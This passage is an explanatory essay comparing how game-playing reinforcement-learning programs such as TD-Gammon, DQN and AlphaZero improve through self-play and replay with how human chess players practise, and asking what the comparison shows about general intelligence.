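# Game-Playing Programs and Human Practice: How Alike Are They, and What Does the Comparison Show About General Intelligence?

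## How programs and people learn a game by repeated play

A game-playing program is software that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go, backgammon or an Atari video game. Programmers built many of the strong ones by writing down what expert players know and adding fast calculation. From the 1950s on, other programmers left out most of that knowledge and wrote programs that play, get a result, and change their own settings so that the choices that led to good results become more likely. The best known of these is AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017. It started from random moves and overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training.

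When a program plays a game millions of times and gets better at it, the process looks much like practice. Some writers treat such programs as evidence about general intelligence, meaning the ability to become competent at a wide range of new tasks rather than skill at one. Others object that people need far less play, carry what they learn to new tasks, and learn with bodies in a physical world. To judge between these views, readers need to know what the programs do when they "practise". They also need to know which procedure "replay" refers to, because researchers use the word for several.

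### From checkers to AlphaZero

The general method is reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and adjusts towards those that led to more reward. Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the boards it could reach by a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage and mobility. Samuel tried two ways of making it learn. One was rote learning, where the program stored the boards it met along with their scores. Finding a stored board at the end of a three-move search in effect extended the search to six moves. With about 53,000 boards on tape, the program played the opening well but the middle game poorly.

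In the other method, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. This is an early form of self-play, in which a program learns from the outcomes of games against copies of itself. Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 to 10 hours of machine play. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he conceded that the much-improved program still could not outplay the masters.

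Samuel also found that his program tended to credit the board position that allowed a spectacular capture, when the credit belonged to quiet moves earlier in the game. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem and have worked on it ever since.

Donald Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) showed that a learner needs little machinery. His MENACE was a set of matchboxes, one for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face in noughts and crosses. Each box held beads in different colours, one colour for each available square. The operator chose a move by shaking the box and seeing which bead rolled to the front. After a loss, the operator removed the bead that had picked each move. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the same colour to each box used, and after a win, three. Boxes for early positions started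 with more beads, so adding or removing one changed their odds only slightly. Michie reasoned that late moves were probably more responsible for the result. In a computer simulation where both sides learned this way, near-expert play emerged after a few hundred games.

Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, far too many to give each its own box. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Gerald Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that instead used a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numerical weights that can give sensible scores to positions that never came up in training. The weights began random and the early games were very poor, some running to thousands of moves where human games take 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, given only the board position as input, the network played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned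 from recorded expert games. A later version, with hand-crafted features and more training, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Tesauro partly credits the dice for the program's success, because they force variety on the games. In a game without chance, two copies of a bad player can settle into a narrow set of positions that never exposes their weaknesses.

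In 2013, DQN (deep Q-network) learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, though it spent far more hours on each game than a human player would. Plaat (2020) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that until then many games researchers had thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful. In 2016, AlphaGo, which combined neural-network learning with a search through possible moves, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play alone.

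### The update rule

DQN's method, Q-learning, is worth writing out, because much of the talk about "replay" makes sense only with the rule in view. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action there. Suppose it takes action a, collects reward r, and lands in state s′. It then changes its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

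The term max Q(s′, a′) is the program's estimate for the best action a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the error, which is the difference between the action's value as calculated from this step and the program's previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the newly calculated value. The discount γ makes later reward count for a little less than immediate reward. A higher α is not always better. Michie's simulated players, which used a different rule, never became infallible against a random opponent, and he attributed this to reinforcements so strong that the program settled on moves too early.

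In a large game, a neural network replaces the table of numbers, and the error determines which way to adjust the weights. The program also has to try actions that look second-best now and then, or it will never learn whether one of them is better.

Suppose a game has three states in a row, A, B and C, and the only action in each is "go forward". Going forward from C ends the game and gives a reward of 1. The other two moves give no reward. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let every estimate start at zero. The estimates should approach the correct values, which are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C.

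The program plays the game once and updates its estimates as it goes. At A it gets no reward and the next state is worth 0, so the estimate for A stays at 0, as does the estimate for B for the same reason. At C the reward arrives, and the estimate becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. After winning this game, the program has learned only that its last move was good. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues, 2017) describes the same limitation. A reward changes only the estimate for the state where it occurs, and the estimate for the state before it doesn't change until the program visits that state again.

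But the program doesn't need to play again to get that other visit. If it has stored the three steps, it can apply the rule to them a second time. A's estimate stays at 0 because the next state, B, is still valued at 0 when A is updated. B's estimate then rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 because C is now valued at 0.5. If the program had instead processed the steps in reverse order (C, B, A), all three estimates would have changed on the first pass.

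| Updates after one game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, playing order | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second pass, playing order | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Third pass, playing order | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Single first pass, reverse order | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.5 |

Every row of the table comes from the same game. The rows differ in how much work the program did on its record of that game, and in what order. Even in reverse order, a single pass has little effect on the early states in a long row, because each step back multiplies the signal by 0.45. In a row of ten states, it would leave the first state's value at less than 0.0004, when the correct value is about 0.39.

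### Four things called replay

The simplest kind of replay is playing the game again, as programs do in self-play. The program makes new moves, meets new positions and gets a new result, and each game adds to the total experience it has used. Tesauro points out that self-play is practical because a computer can simulate a board game completely and generate as many games as anyone wants to run, while a program learning to trade shares may have only a fixed stretch of history to learn from.

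The second pass in the table used experience replay, in which the program stores past moves and their results and learns from them again without playing again. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Long-Ji Lin (1992) defined an experience as four items (the state, the action, the next state and the reward). He criticized the standard methods for using each experience once and then discarding it, which is wasteful when some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are expensive. He also noted that replaying a sequence backwards can spread credit faster.

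Lin warned that old experience misleads a learner if the rules of the environment have changed since, and that replaying one event too often makes the learner overfit to it. In his example, an action brings a heavy penalty 80 per cent of the time. A learner that escapes the penalty once, and then trains repeatedly on that escape, will come to rate the action as harmless.

In imagined play, the program practises inside its own learned model of the game instead of in the game itself. The model predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action, so the program can learn from moves it never made, whereas experience replay can only repeat what happened. What the program learns this way is only as good as the model. Richard Sutton gave the name Dyna to designs that learn such a model while acting and use it for planning at the same time. Sutton's version chose practice situations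 at random. Lin thought this inefficient because many of them would never occur in reality, so he had his program try every action from the states it had actually visited.

Experience replay and imagined play both aim at better sample efficiency, which means needing less experience of a task to reach a given level.

The last procedure is restarting from a saved position, and Go-Explore is the clearest example. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues built it for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two Atari games on which other methods had failed (*Go-Explore*, 2019). Rewards in such games are so rare that a beginner pressing buttons at random has almost nothing to learn from. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, counting screens that look alike as one place. It repeatedly picks a promising entry, restores the simulator's saved state to return there instantly, and explores from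 there with random actions. It adds any new places to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

This yields a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves exactly the same way every time. So in a later phase, called "robustification", a network trains on the best routes as if they were an expert's demonstrations, with some randomness added to the game. In *First return, then explore*, the fuller account by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), the resulting players averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for the average human. On Pitfall they scored 6,954, just above the human average of 6,463; earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions.

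People can sometimes return to an earlier point in a game. A chess student, for example, can set up a position from last week's game and play it out again. But nobody can return to the middle of a tennis rally, and neither can a robot unless it trains in simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of their program that returns to a chosen place by playing its way there.

### AlphaZero's training loop

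AlphaZero mostly practices in the simplest way, by playing game after game against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the full procedure. The program starts with perfect knowledge of the rules, a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, and random weights. It has no opening book, table of piece values or human games to study.

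The network takes in a position and outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a single number v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). At the start of training, neither output is useful.

Before each move, the program runs a search of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves through the tree of possible continuations. At every branch it favours moves that have a high probability in p, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running averages for the moves that led there. The program then counts how many simulations began with each move. If 400 began with one pawn move, 240 with another and 160 with a knight move, the search gives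 those moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Silver and colleagues call this list of probabilities π, and the program draws its move from it. The program also adds random noise at the top of the tree so that the search doesn't always look at the same few moves.

This search resembles imagined play, except that the program works out the consequences of its moves from the game's rules, which its designers supplied, rather than from a model it had to learn.

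The same network plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules then fix the result z as −1, 0 or +1. Each position from the game now comes with two targets: the search's probabilities π and the final result z. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted result and the real one. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and the third discourages very large weights. If the network gave that first pawn move a probability of 0.3 and the search gave it 0.5, training pushes the 0.3 upwards. The next search starts from a better first guess, so its 800 simulations go to better moves and it produces better targets. AlphaZero uses the updated weights for new games straight away. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, switched to a new version only after it beat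 the old one by a margin of 55 per cent.

Unlike the three-state example, which passes value back one step at a time, AlphaZero assigns credit by giving every position in a won game, including the opening, the target +1 for the winning side. This must cause errors, as when the program blunders on move 12 but wins anyway and the position after the blunder still gets +1. These errors average out only over a great many games.

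AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games and nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and another 64 training the network. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions each, or about 65 positions per game played. A chess game of forty moves a side contains about eighty positions, so on average AlphaZero used each position about once or less. It got its strength almost entirely from new games rather than from going over old ones. In a 100-game match it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues trained separate networks for shogi and Go, each starting from random settings, so nothing carried over from chess.

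### How a person practises

A person seems to learn chess or Go quite differently from a program. Plaat writes that playing Go well takes years of training, and that China, Korea and Japan have schools devoted to it. A teacher can stop a game to explain why a move was bad, whereas AlphaZero gets one number at the end. Students also learn from other people's games by reading books and studying annotated matches. They get tired and careless, then sleep and come back the next day. They also play far fewer games than programs do. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, fewer than TD-Gammon played to reach an intermediate level.

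Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top backgammon players, wrote to Tesauro that TD-Gammon learns from experience in much the same way as humans do, but that it can play "many more games than a human can play". Samuel had earlier compared learning times instead of numbers of games. He estimated that his rote-learning program would need at least twenty times as many stored boards before its middle game improved much, which would take an impractical amount of machine time. He added in a footnote that a checker master probably spends more than that much time becoming a master.

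## The argument that replaying a game is like practising a skill

Woolsey's remark treats self-play as a kind of practice. Plaat does the same for AlphaGo Zero, noting that the way it learns resembles human learning. A conclusion about general intelligence needs more than this resemblance, and the missing steps are easier to judge when written out:

1. People become good at a game by playing it many times and changing how they play in light of the results.
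2. AlphaZero also becomes good at a game by playing it many times and changing how it plays in light of the results.
3. When two learners improve at the same game in this way, similar processes inside them produce the improvement.
4. In people, the process that turns practice into skill is part of general intelligence, because it also lets them learn many other kinds of task.
5. So AlphaZero has part of what makes people generally intelligent, and its success counts as progress towards general intelligence.

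### Three versions of the argument

In the weak version, which includes only premises 1 and 2, people and programs both improve through feedback. In the middle version, which adds premise 3, they also learn by a similar process. The strong version is the whole argument, including the claim about general intelligence.

If the weak version is true, both programs and people should get better as they play more, and should stop getting better if someone scrambles the results they learn from. Hardly anyone doubts this, but it doesn't establish much, because Michie's matchboxes also improved through feedback, even though a matchbox that gains a bead after a draw isn't doing what a chess student does.

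If the middle version is true, people and programs should need roughly similar numbers of games to reach a given level, pick up ideas in a similar order, and make similar mistakes as they learn. A change to the game that slows learning in one should slow it in the other. Brain recordings should show activity that has the same function as the program's update rule. A program may finish sooner because its hardware is faster, but faster hardware doesn't explain why it would need more games.

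If the strong version is right, learning one game should reduce the experience needed to learn the next, and programs that excel at chess should also do well at games nobody prepared them for. "AlphaZero" can mean either the trained player or the training method. The trained chess player can't play shogi at all, but the method did carry over to other games. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from scaling the random noise to the typical number of legal moves. So a defender of the strong version can concede that the trained player doesn't generalise and still claim that the method is a step towards general intelligence.

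### What the defenders claim

Plaat compares self-play to human practice using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. A child who works out six times seven often enough eventually answers 42 without effort. In AlphaZero, the search is the slow part, and its results train a network that then quickly evaluates positions. Plaat concludes that learning by self-play exists in both AI and human intelligence, and adds that AlphaZero "learns much faster than human champions", taking days rather than years. This is partly because the opponent in self-play improves along with the learner, so the exercises go from easy to hard, as they do in school.

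This is a qualified defence of the middle version. In the textbook (current text dated October 2026, preface April 2020), Plaat also points out that nobody knows how similar human and artificial thought processes are. Plaat is cautious about the strong version. Success at three games hints at general intelligence, but it is more accurate to say that DeepMind trained three almost identical systems, each able to play one game.

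Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, defend the strong version with a different argument. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward in an environment. A squirrel whose only goal is to be less hungry still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The simple goal produces many abilities because the squirrel's world is complicated. Their main example from AI is Go. Researchers had long treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero had a single reward, the result of the game, and learned all of these abilities as an integrated whole.

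From this they conjecture that a powerful reinforcement learner in an environment as rich as the natural world would develop general intelligence. They concede that the games are far narrower than anything an animal faces, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience the learner would need. On their account, a program's breadth comes from its environment, so even perfect chess would not make it general, and Go is only a small demonstration of the principle.

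TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is too vague to test and is supported only by solutions that are consistent with it. This is a serious objection, because for almost any ability one can think up a reward that the ability would serve. Silver, Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and make the stronger claim that simple rewards chosen for other purposes will do. In their example, an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects, which could eventually require tools, vehicles and a company. But nobody has run the pebble experiment, and Go supports the stronger claim only for abilities useful in Go. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that maximising reward explains knowledge, language or generalisation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to relying entirely on a reward that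 is a single number.

Two of the hypothesis's proponents, Silver and Sutton, later became more critical of the game programs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that self-play agents "did not leap the gap" from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in reality. Language models, which learn from human text, achieved the breadth that the game programs lacked, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton want to combine the two in agents that learn over years from a continuous stream of experience, as people do, with rewards that come from measurable effects in the world. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this idea.

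Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't depend on the middle version, and they partly reject it. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It began with about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, and won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They stress that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, and they regard this as an advantage. If they are right, programs could progress towards general intelligence without learning as people do. Evidence against the middle version would then not refute their position, though it would remove the reason for calling the training "practice".

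### Marcus's reply

The psychologist Gary Marcus answered early. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this with a simple formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. But DeepMind's programmers built a tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and a type of network layer that detects the same pattern wherever it appears into AlphaZero. Marcus notes that DeepMind's earlier Atari player had no built-in rules or search, and suspects that it would have failed at Go. He infers that part of AlphaZero's strength comes from what its designers supplied.

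This counts against the middle version because Marcus objects to how specific AlphaZero's built-in knowledge is, not to how little it has. He thinks people have a great deal built in, such as some grasp of objects and of other people's intentions, but nothing as specific as the rules of Go. That is why a person can learn a new game from an explanation, or switch to a board of another size, while AlphaZero needs a programmer. On the strong version, he accepts that the method probably suits two-player games with no chance, no hidden information and a clear winner, but he expects it to work less well the more a task differs from these.

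Some items on Marcus's list seem less important than he suggested. AlphaGo Zero made use of the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not, and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Silver and colleagues also tried representing chess and shogi moves as a plain list instead of a grid matched to the board. Training was slightly slower, but the result was almost the same. Plaat explains that a later DeepMind program, MuZero, works out the rules for itself. That leaves the tree search, which Marcus emphasised most.

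Marcus's doubts about how widely the method applies have held up less well. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero, and mathematics is very different from board games. But formal proof shares the features that Marcus thought the method depends on: exact rules, no hidden information, and a checker that always gives a definite result.

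The wider dispute is now about how much knowledge designers should build in. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* recounts Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that the biggest advances have come from a lot of computation and very little built-in knowledge. But Silver, Singh and colleagues, Sutton among them, accept that some knowledge must come before learning, since a newborn gazelle can't learn by trial and error to run from lions. They expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer.

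### Which human process, and what to count

So far "practice" has meant what one person does, but writers on AlphaZero compare its training with at least three different things, and the result of the comparison depends on which one they choose.

| Human counterpart of the training | Who needed fewer games? | Who needed less calendar time? |
|---|---|---|
| One player's career (chess) | The player, with about 180,000 against 44 million | AlphaZero, with 9 hours against decades |
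| All human play (Go) | Probably AlphaZero, with 21 million | AlphaZero, with 34 hours against thousands of years |
| Evolution | Nobody can say, since evolution played no games | AlphaZero, if its designers' own evolution doesn't count |

The career figure is for the previous section's player, who plays ten games a day for fifty years. AlphaZero played about 240 times as many games in nine hours. It finished so quickly because it moved fast and played many games at once, which has nothing to do with learning well. At 40 milliseconds a move, a game of eighty moves takes about three seconds, and 5,000 chips were playing simultaneously. Together they played for 45,000 hours, which would take a single chip about five years without a break. A popular rule prescribes 10,000 hours of focused practice for reaching the top of a field. Plaat notes that researchers dispute the rule, but even by that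 generous standard, the person spends fewer hours playing than the chips did.

Plaat's statement that AlphaZero learns faster than human champions is therefore true only of calendar time. It is compatible with Plaat's description, in the same chapter of the textbook, of such programs as having low sample efficiency, which measures how much data they need to learn rather than how long they take.

Computation is harder to compare. At 800 simulations a move, AlphaZero's chess training involved up to 2.8 trillion position evaluations. In the Scientific American article *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, Stockfish contributor Daylen Yang calls 5,000 of Google's chips "a lot of computing". A person looks at far fewer positions, but the brain does a lot of work on each one, and there is no agreed way to convert that work into network evaluations.

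In a passage that Marcus quotes, DeepMind's researchers compared AlphaGo Zero's few days of training with the millions of Go games that humankind has played over thousands of years. "Millions" must be far too low. If a million people each play one game a week, they play 500,000 games a week and pass AlphaZero's 21 million in about ten months. By this standard AlphaZero learned from fewer games than humankind did, though most of the human games added nothing to anyone's knowledge of Go. A tradition in which people write books, found schools and pass on the best ideas may be a good counterpart for AlphaZero's training, but comparing the two abandons the original claim that the training is like one person practising a skill.

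Evolution matters to the comparison because AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and a baby's brain doesn't. Silver, Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution may explain the baby's brain and that trial and error may explain the adult's. Some writers call evolution itself a slow form of learning. Marcus replies that "learning" would then cover any change, so rock formations would be a product of learning too. A fair comparison that counts a billion years of evolution as part of the chess player's training must also count them as part of AlphaZero's, since evolved brains designed it. Ten of the seventeen people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper had already worked on AlphaGo.

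A claim about practice should compare the program's training with one player's career, because practice is done by a single person. But counting only that player's games understates the experience they draw on, since books and teachers pass on what other people learned from their own games. Some writers call the comparison unfair for this reason. Whether to count hours or games depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a strong chess program by tomorrow should count hours. For general intelligence, the number of games matters more, because few tasks outside games can be run in three seconds on 5,000 machines at once. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

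### When an argument from analogy succeeds

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two things and infers a further one. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) show how much such arguments differ in strength. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that some have moons. He thought it reasonable that they might also have living creatures. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann found that meperidine, a compound with a structure like morphine's, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed that it did.

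Reid listed more similarities, but he had no reason to think that moons or a spinning axis produce life, whereas a drug's structure does help to determine its effects. The philosopher Mary Hesse called such links within one side of a comparison "vertical" relations, and the likenesses between the two sides "horizontal" ones. A good analogy needs a vertical link between the known similarity and the inferred one, and no known difference that would break that link. Even then, the analogy only makes the conclusion plausible enough to be worth testing. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no general formula separates good analogies from bad, so each one has to be judged on the facts of its own case.

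In the strong version, the vertical link should be between skill at a game and general intelligence. People do have such a link, but it seems to run from general intelligence to skill, which is the wrong way for the argument. A person who takes up chess can already follow an explanation of the rules, remember other games and understand what a teacher means, and these general abilities help to produce the skill. If a program reaches the same skill by another route, that gives no reason to infer that it has these abilities. Plaat explains that people infer them anyway because they see a machine do something that only a very clever person could do, and expect it to do as well at other tasks because a person would.

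The middle version depends on premise 3, the step from similar improvement to a similar process, and the history of chess programs counts against that step. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish later played far beyond human level. Both used evaluation rules that experts had written and tuned. Neither program had practised, so strong play alone doesn't show human-like practice. AlphaZero does learn from its own games, and it searches more selectively than Stockfish, examining 80,000 positions a second against 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", but it is still some way from how a person plays, because people can't examine even a hundred positions in a second.

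Better evidence would come from looking inside the program, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tried to do. The researchers ran positions from 100,000 human games through the network at successive stages of its training. They checked whether a simple formula could recover human chess concepts, such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces, from the activity in each layer. For many concepts it could, although AlphaZero had not trained on human games. It had also discovered the twelve openings that people play most.

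This is a real similarity in what the two have learned, but it could come from chess itself rather than from a similarity in how they learned. An exposed king loses games whoever is playing, so any learner that gets good enough will probably learn to recognise the danger. There are also differences in what they learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and work with four leading grandmasters that revealed a difference in aims. AlphaZero learns to judge a position on the assumption that both sides will play the best moves, while a person can choose a slightly worse move because this particular opponent will find it hard to answer.

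## Records of long practice: chess players and AlphaZero

Records of long practice can test two predictions of the middle version, one about the amount of play and one about the order of ideas. They also show whether improvement slows in a similar way for people and AlphaZero. Psychologists have collected records of human practice for about a century. DeepMind's researchers saved copies of AlphaZero's network throughout training and later examined what each copy had learned.

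### The power law of practice

People who repeat a task usually speed up a lot at first and then by less and less. In 1981 the AI researchers Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that one formula describes this pattern across a wide range of tasks, from rolling cigars to playing a solitaire card game:

T = B × N^(−α)

Here T is the time a person takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time for the first attempt, and α measures how fast the person learns. If the first attempt takes 100 seconds and α is 0.4, the tenth takes about 40 seconds, the hundredth about 16 and the thousandth about 6. Every tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by the same proportion, about 60 per cent, so a person who needs nine more attempts to achieve that cut after the first attempt needs 900 more after the hundredth.

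Newell and Rosenbloom also gave a fuller version, T = A + B(N + E)^(−α). A is a limit that practice cannot beat, such as the speed of the cigar machine, and E is any practice before the record began. E is zero for AlphaZero, because its network starts from random weights, but it is almost never zero for an adult who starts a new task, and researchers have to estimate it from the curve.

Other psychologists think the curve is exponential, T = A + B × e^(−αN). On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, while on a power curve that fraction shrinks with practice. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted both formulas to 7,910 learning records from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in every data set that kept individuals separate. Averaging different people's times biased the results towards the power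 law.

For example, suppose two people each start 8 seconds above their best possible time. One halves that gap every 10 attempts and the other every 100, so both follow exact exponentials. Their average gap first halves after 26 attempts, but the next halving takes another 74 and the one after that 100. The fast learner makes most of the early gains and then has almost nothing left to gain, so the average takes longer to halve even though each person's own halving time stays the same.

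Evans, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, agree that the power law came from averaging. But they object that exponential curves also assume that the speed-up always slows steadily, when sometimes it clearly doesn't. For most of the types of experiment they cover, the best description was a "delayed exponential", in which people improve slowly at first and only later settle into the exponential pattern.

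*Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) examined a long record of someone learning a simple assembly task and found slumps and breakthroughs that a smooth curve hides. It traced one slump to a mismatch between the person's level of skill and the surroundings in which they had to use that skill.

All of these formulas describe speed, but chess players are judged by their results against other players. A player who moves in half the time may still choose bad moves.

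### How many hours it takes

Ericsson (2006) recounts that psychologists traditionally explained differences between experts by experience and innate talent. K. Anders Ericsson explained them by deliberate practice, which is effortful, includes feedback and is designed to improve particular weaknesses. In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer studied violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. They asked each violinist to estimate how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since they took up the instrument. By the age of 18 the best violinists had practised for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones for 5,300, and students training to become music teachers for 3,400.

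The popular 10,000-hour rule comes from the average practice time that the best group of violinists had accumulated by age 20. About half of the ten violinists in that group had practiced less than that, so 10,000 hours was not a threshold.

Neil Charness and colleagues reported in 2005 that chess grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours studying alone during their first ten years of serious play, nearly five times as many as intermediate players. AlphaZero trains by playing full games from the starting position. It does no deliberate practice in this sense, because it never identifies a weakness, such as rook endings, and trains on it separately.

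Other chess data suggest a larger role for playing games. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 104 Argentine players in 2007 and found that hours spent playing and practising with other people predicted a player's rating somewhat better than hours spent alone. Players who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average, but individual totals ranged from 3,016 to 23,608. Some players had put in more than 25,000 hours and still weren't masters.

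In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variance in performance in games (later corrected to 24) and about 1 per cent in the professions. Ericsson replied that many of the studies had counted activities that weren't deliberate practice.

The 26 per cent is a share of variance, so it describes only differences between the people in the sample. It does not mean that practice supplies 26 per cent of a player's skill and talent the rest. If every member of a chess club had practised for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, though none of them could have played well without it. Errors in counting the hours also lower the figure.

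The hours of practice may not have caused the skill. Children who win early games enjoy chess more and attract better coaches, so they practise more, while those who keep losing give up and never appear in surveys of tournament players. The hours are also mostly guesses, made by adults trying to remember their weekly routine at the age of nine. Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained 20 per cent of the variance in performance in studies that used interviews about the past, 12 per cent in those that used questionnaires, and only 5 per cent in those where people kept a log. Perhaps people who know they became good overestimate how much they practised. Logs also tend to cover shorter periods, which could also lower the figure.

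Nobody has assigned children at random to 10,000 hours of chess, an experiment that would show how much of a player's skill comes from practice. The nearest thing is the family of László Polgár, who decided before his three daughters were born that he would raise them to excel. Two became grandmasters and the third an international master. But the sisters had their parents' genes as well as their father's lessons, and there was no untrained sister to compare them with.

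### What the practice builds

Chess practice improves people's memory for positions from real games rather than their memory in general. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed this in 1973 with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory on another board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three players placed only three or four correctly.

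Chase and Simon's explanation was chunking. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it, that a player recognises as a single unit. Everybody's short-term memory holds only a handful of units, but a master's units contain more pieces. Chase and Simon found the edges of the chunks by timing the players, who put down related pieces in quick bursts and paused for more than two seconds between groups. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. Later experiments showed that masters also have a small advantage on random boards, which fits the theory because randomly placed pieces sometimes form a familiar group.

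Memory for digits works in the same way. In 1980 Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student with an ordinary memory who practised recalling strings of digits in their laboratory. After more than 230 hours, he could recall 79 digits, up from 7. He was a keen runner and grouped the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile. The researchers counted his hours of practice instead of relying on recall, and they hadn't picked him for his talent. But the record covers only one person. When they gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six. Chess skill also carries over poorly to other tasks.

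Rosenbloom and Newell used chunking to explain why improvement slows. Small patterns turn up in almost every game, so a beginner learns them quickly and uses them all the time. Larger patterns are rarer, so a player waits longer to meet each one and benefits less often from knowing it.

Recognising patterns also saves calculation. *Computers and chess masters* contrasts human players, who concentrate on a few promising possibilities, with the exhaustive search that the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed for a chess machine. AlphaZero's search is selective too. People need chunks to rebuild a position after a five-second glance, but AlphaZero's network receives every square exactly at every move. If it has learned patterns like a master's, this must be because they help in judging positions.

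### What AlphaZero learned, and when

AlphaZero's record is much cleaner than any of the human ones. The computer logs the games, so nobody has to rely on memory, and researchers can repeat the training from different random weights. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used this record to look for human chess concepts in the network, examining copies saved during a run of a million training steps.

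A concept, for this purpose, is any rule that assigns a number to a position. Some of the rules came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, each layer of the network and each saved copy, they fitted a formula called a probe:

g(z) = w · z + b

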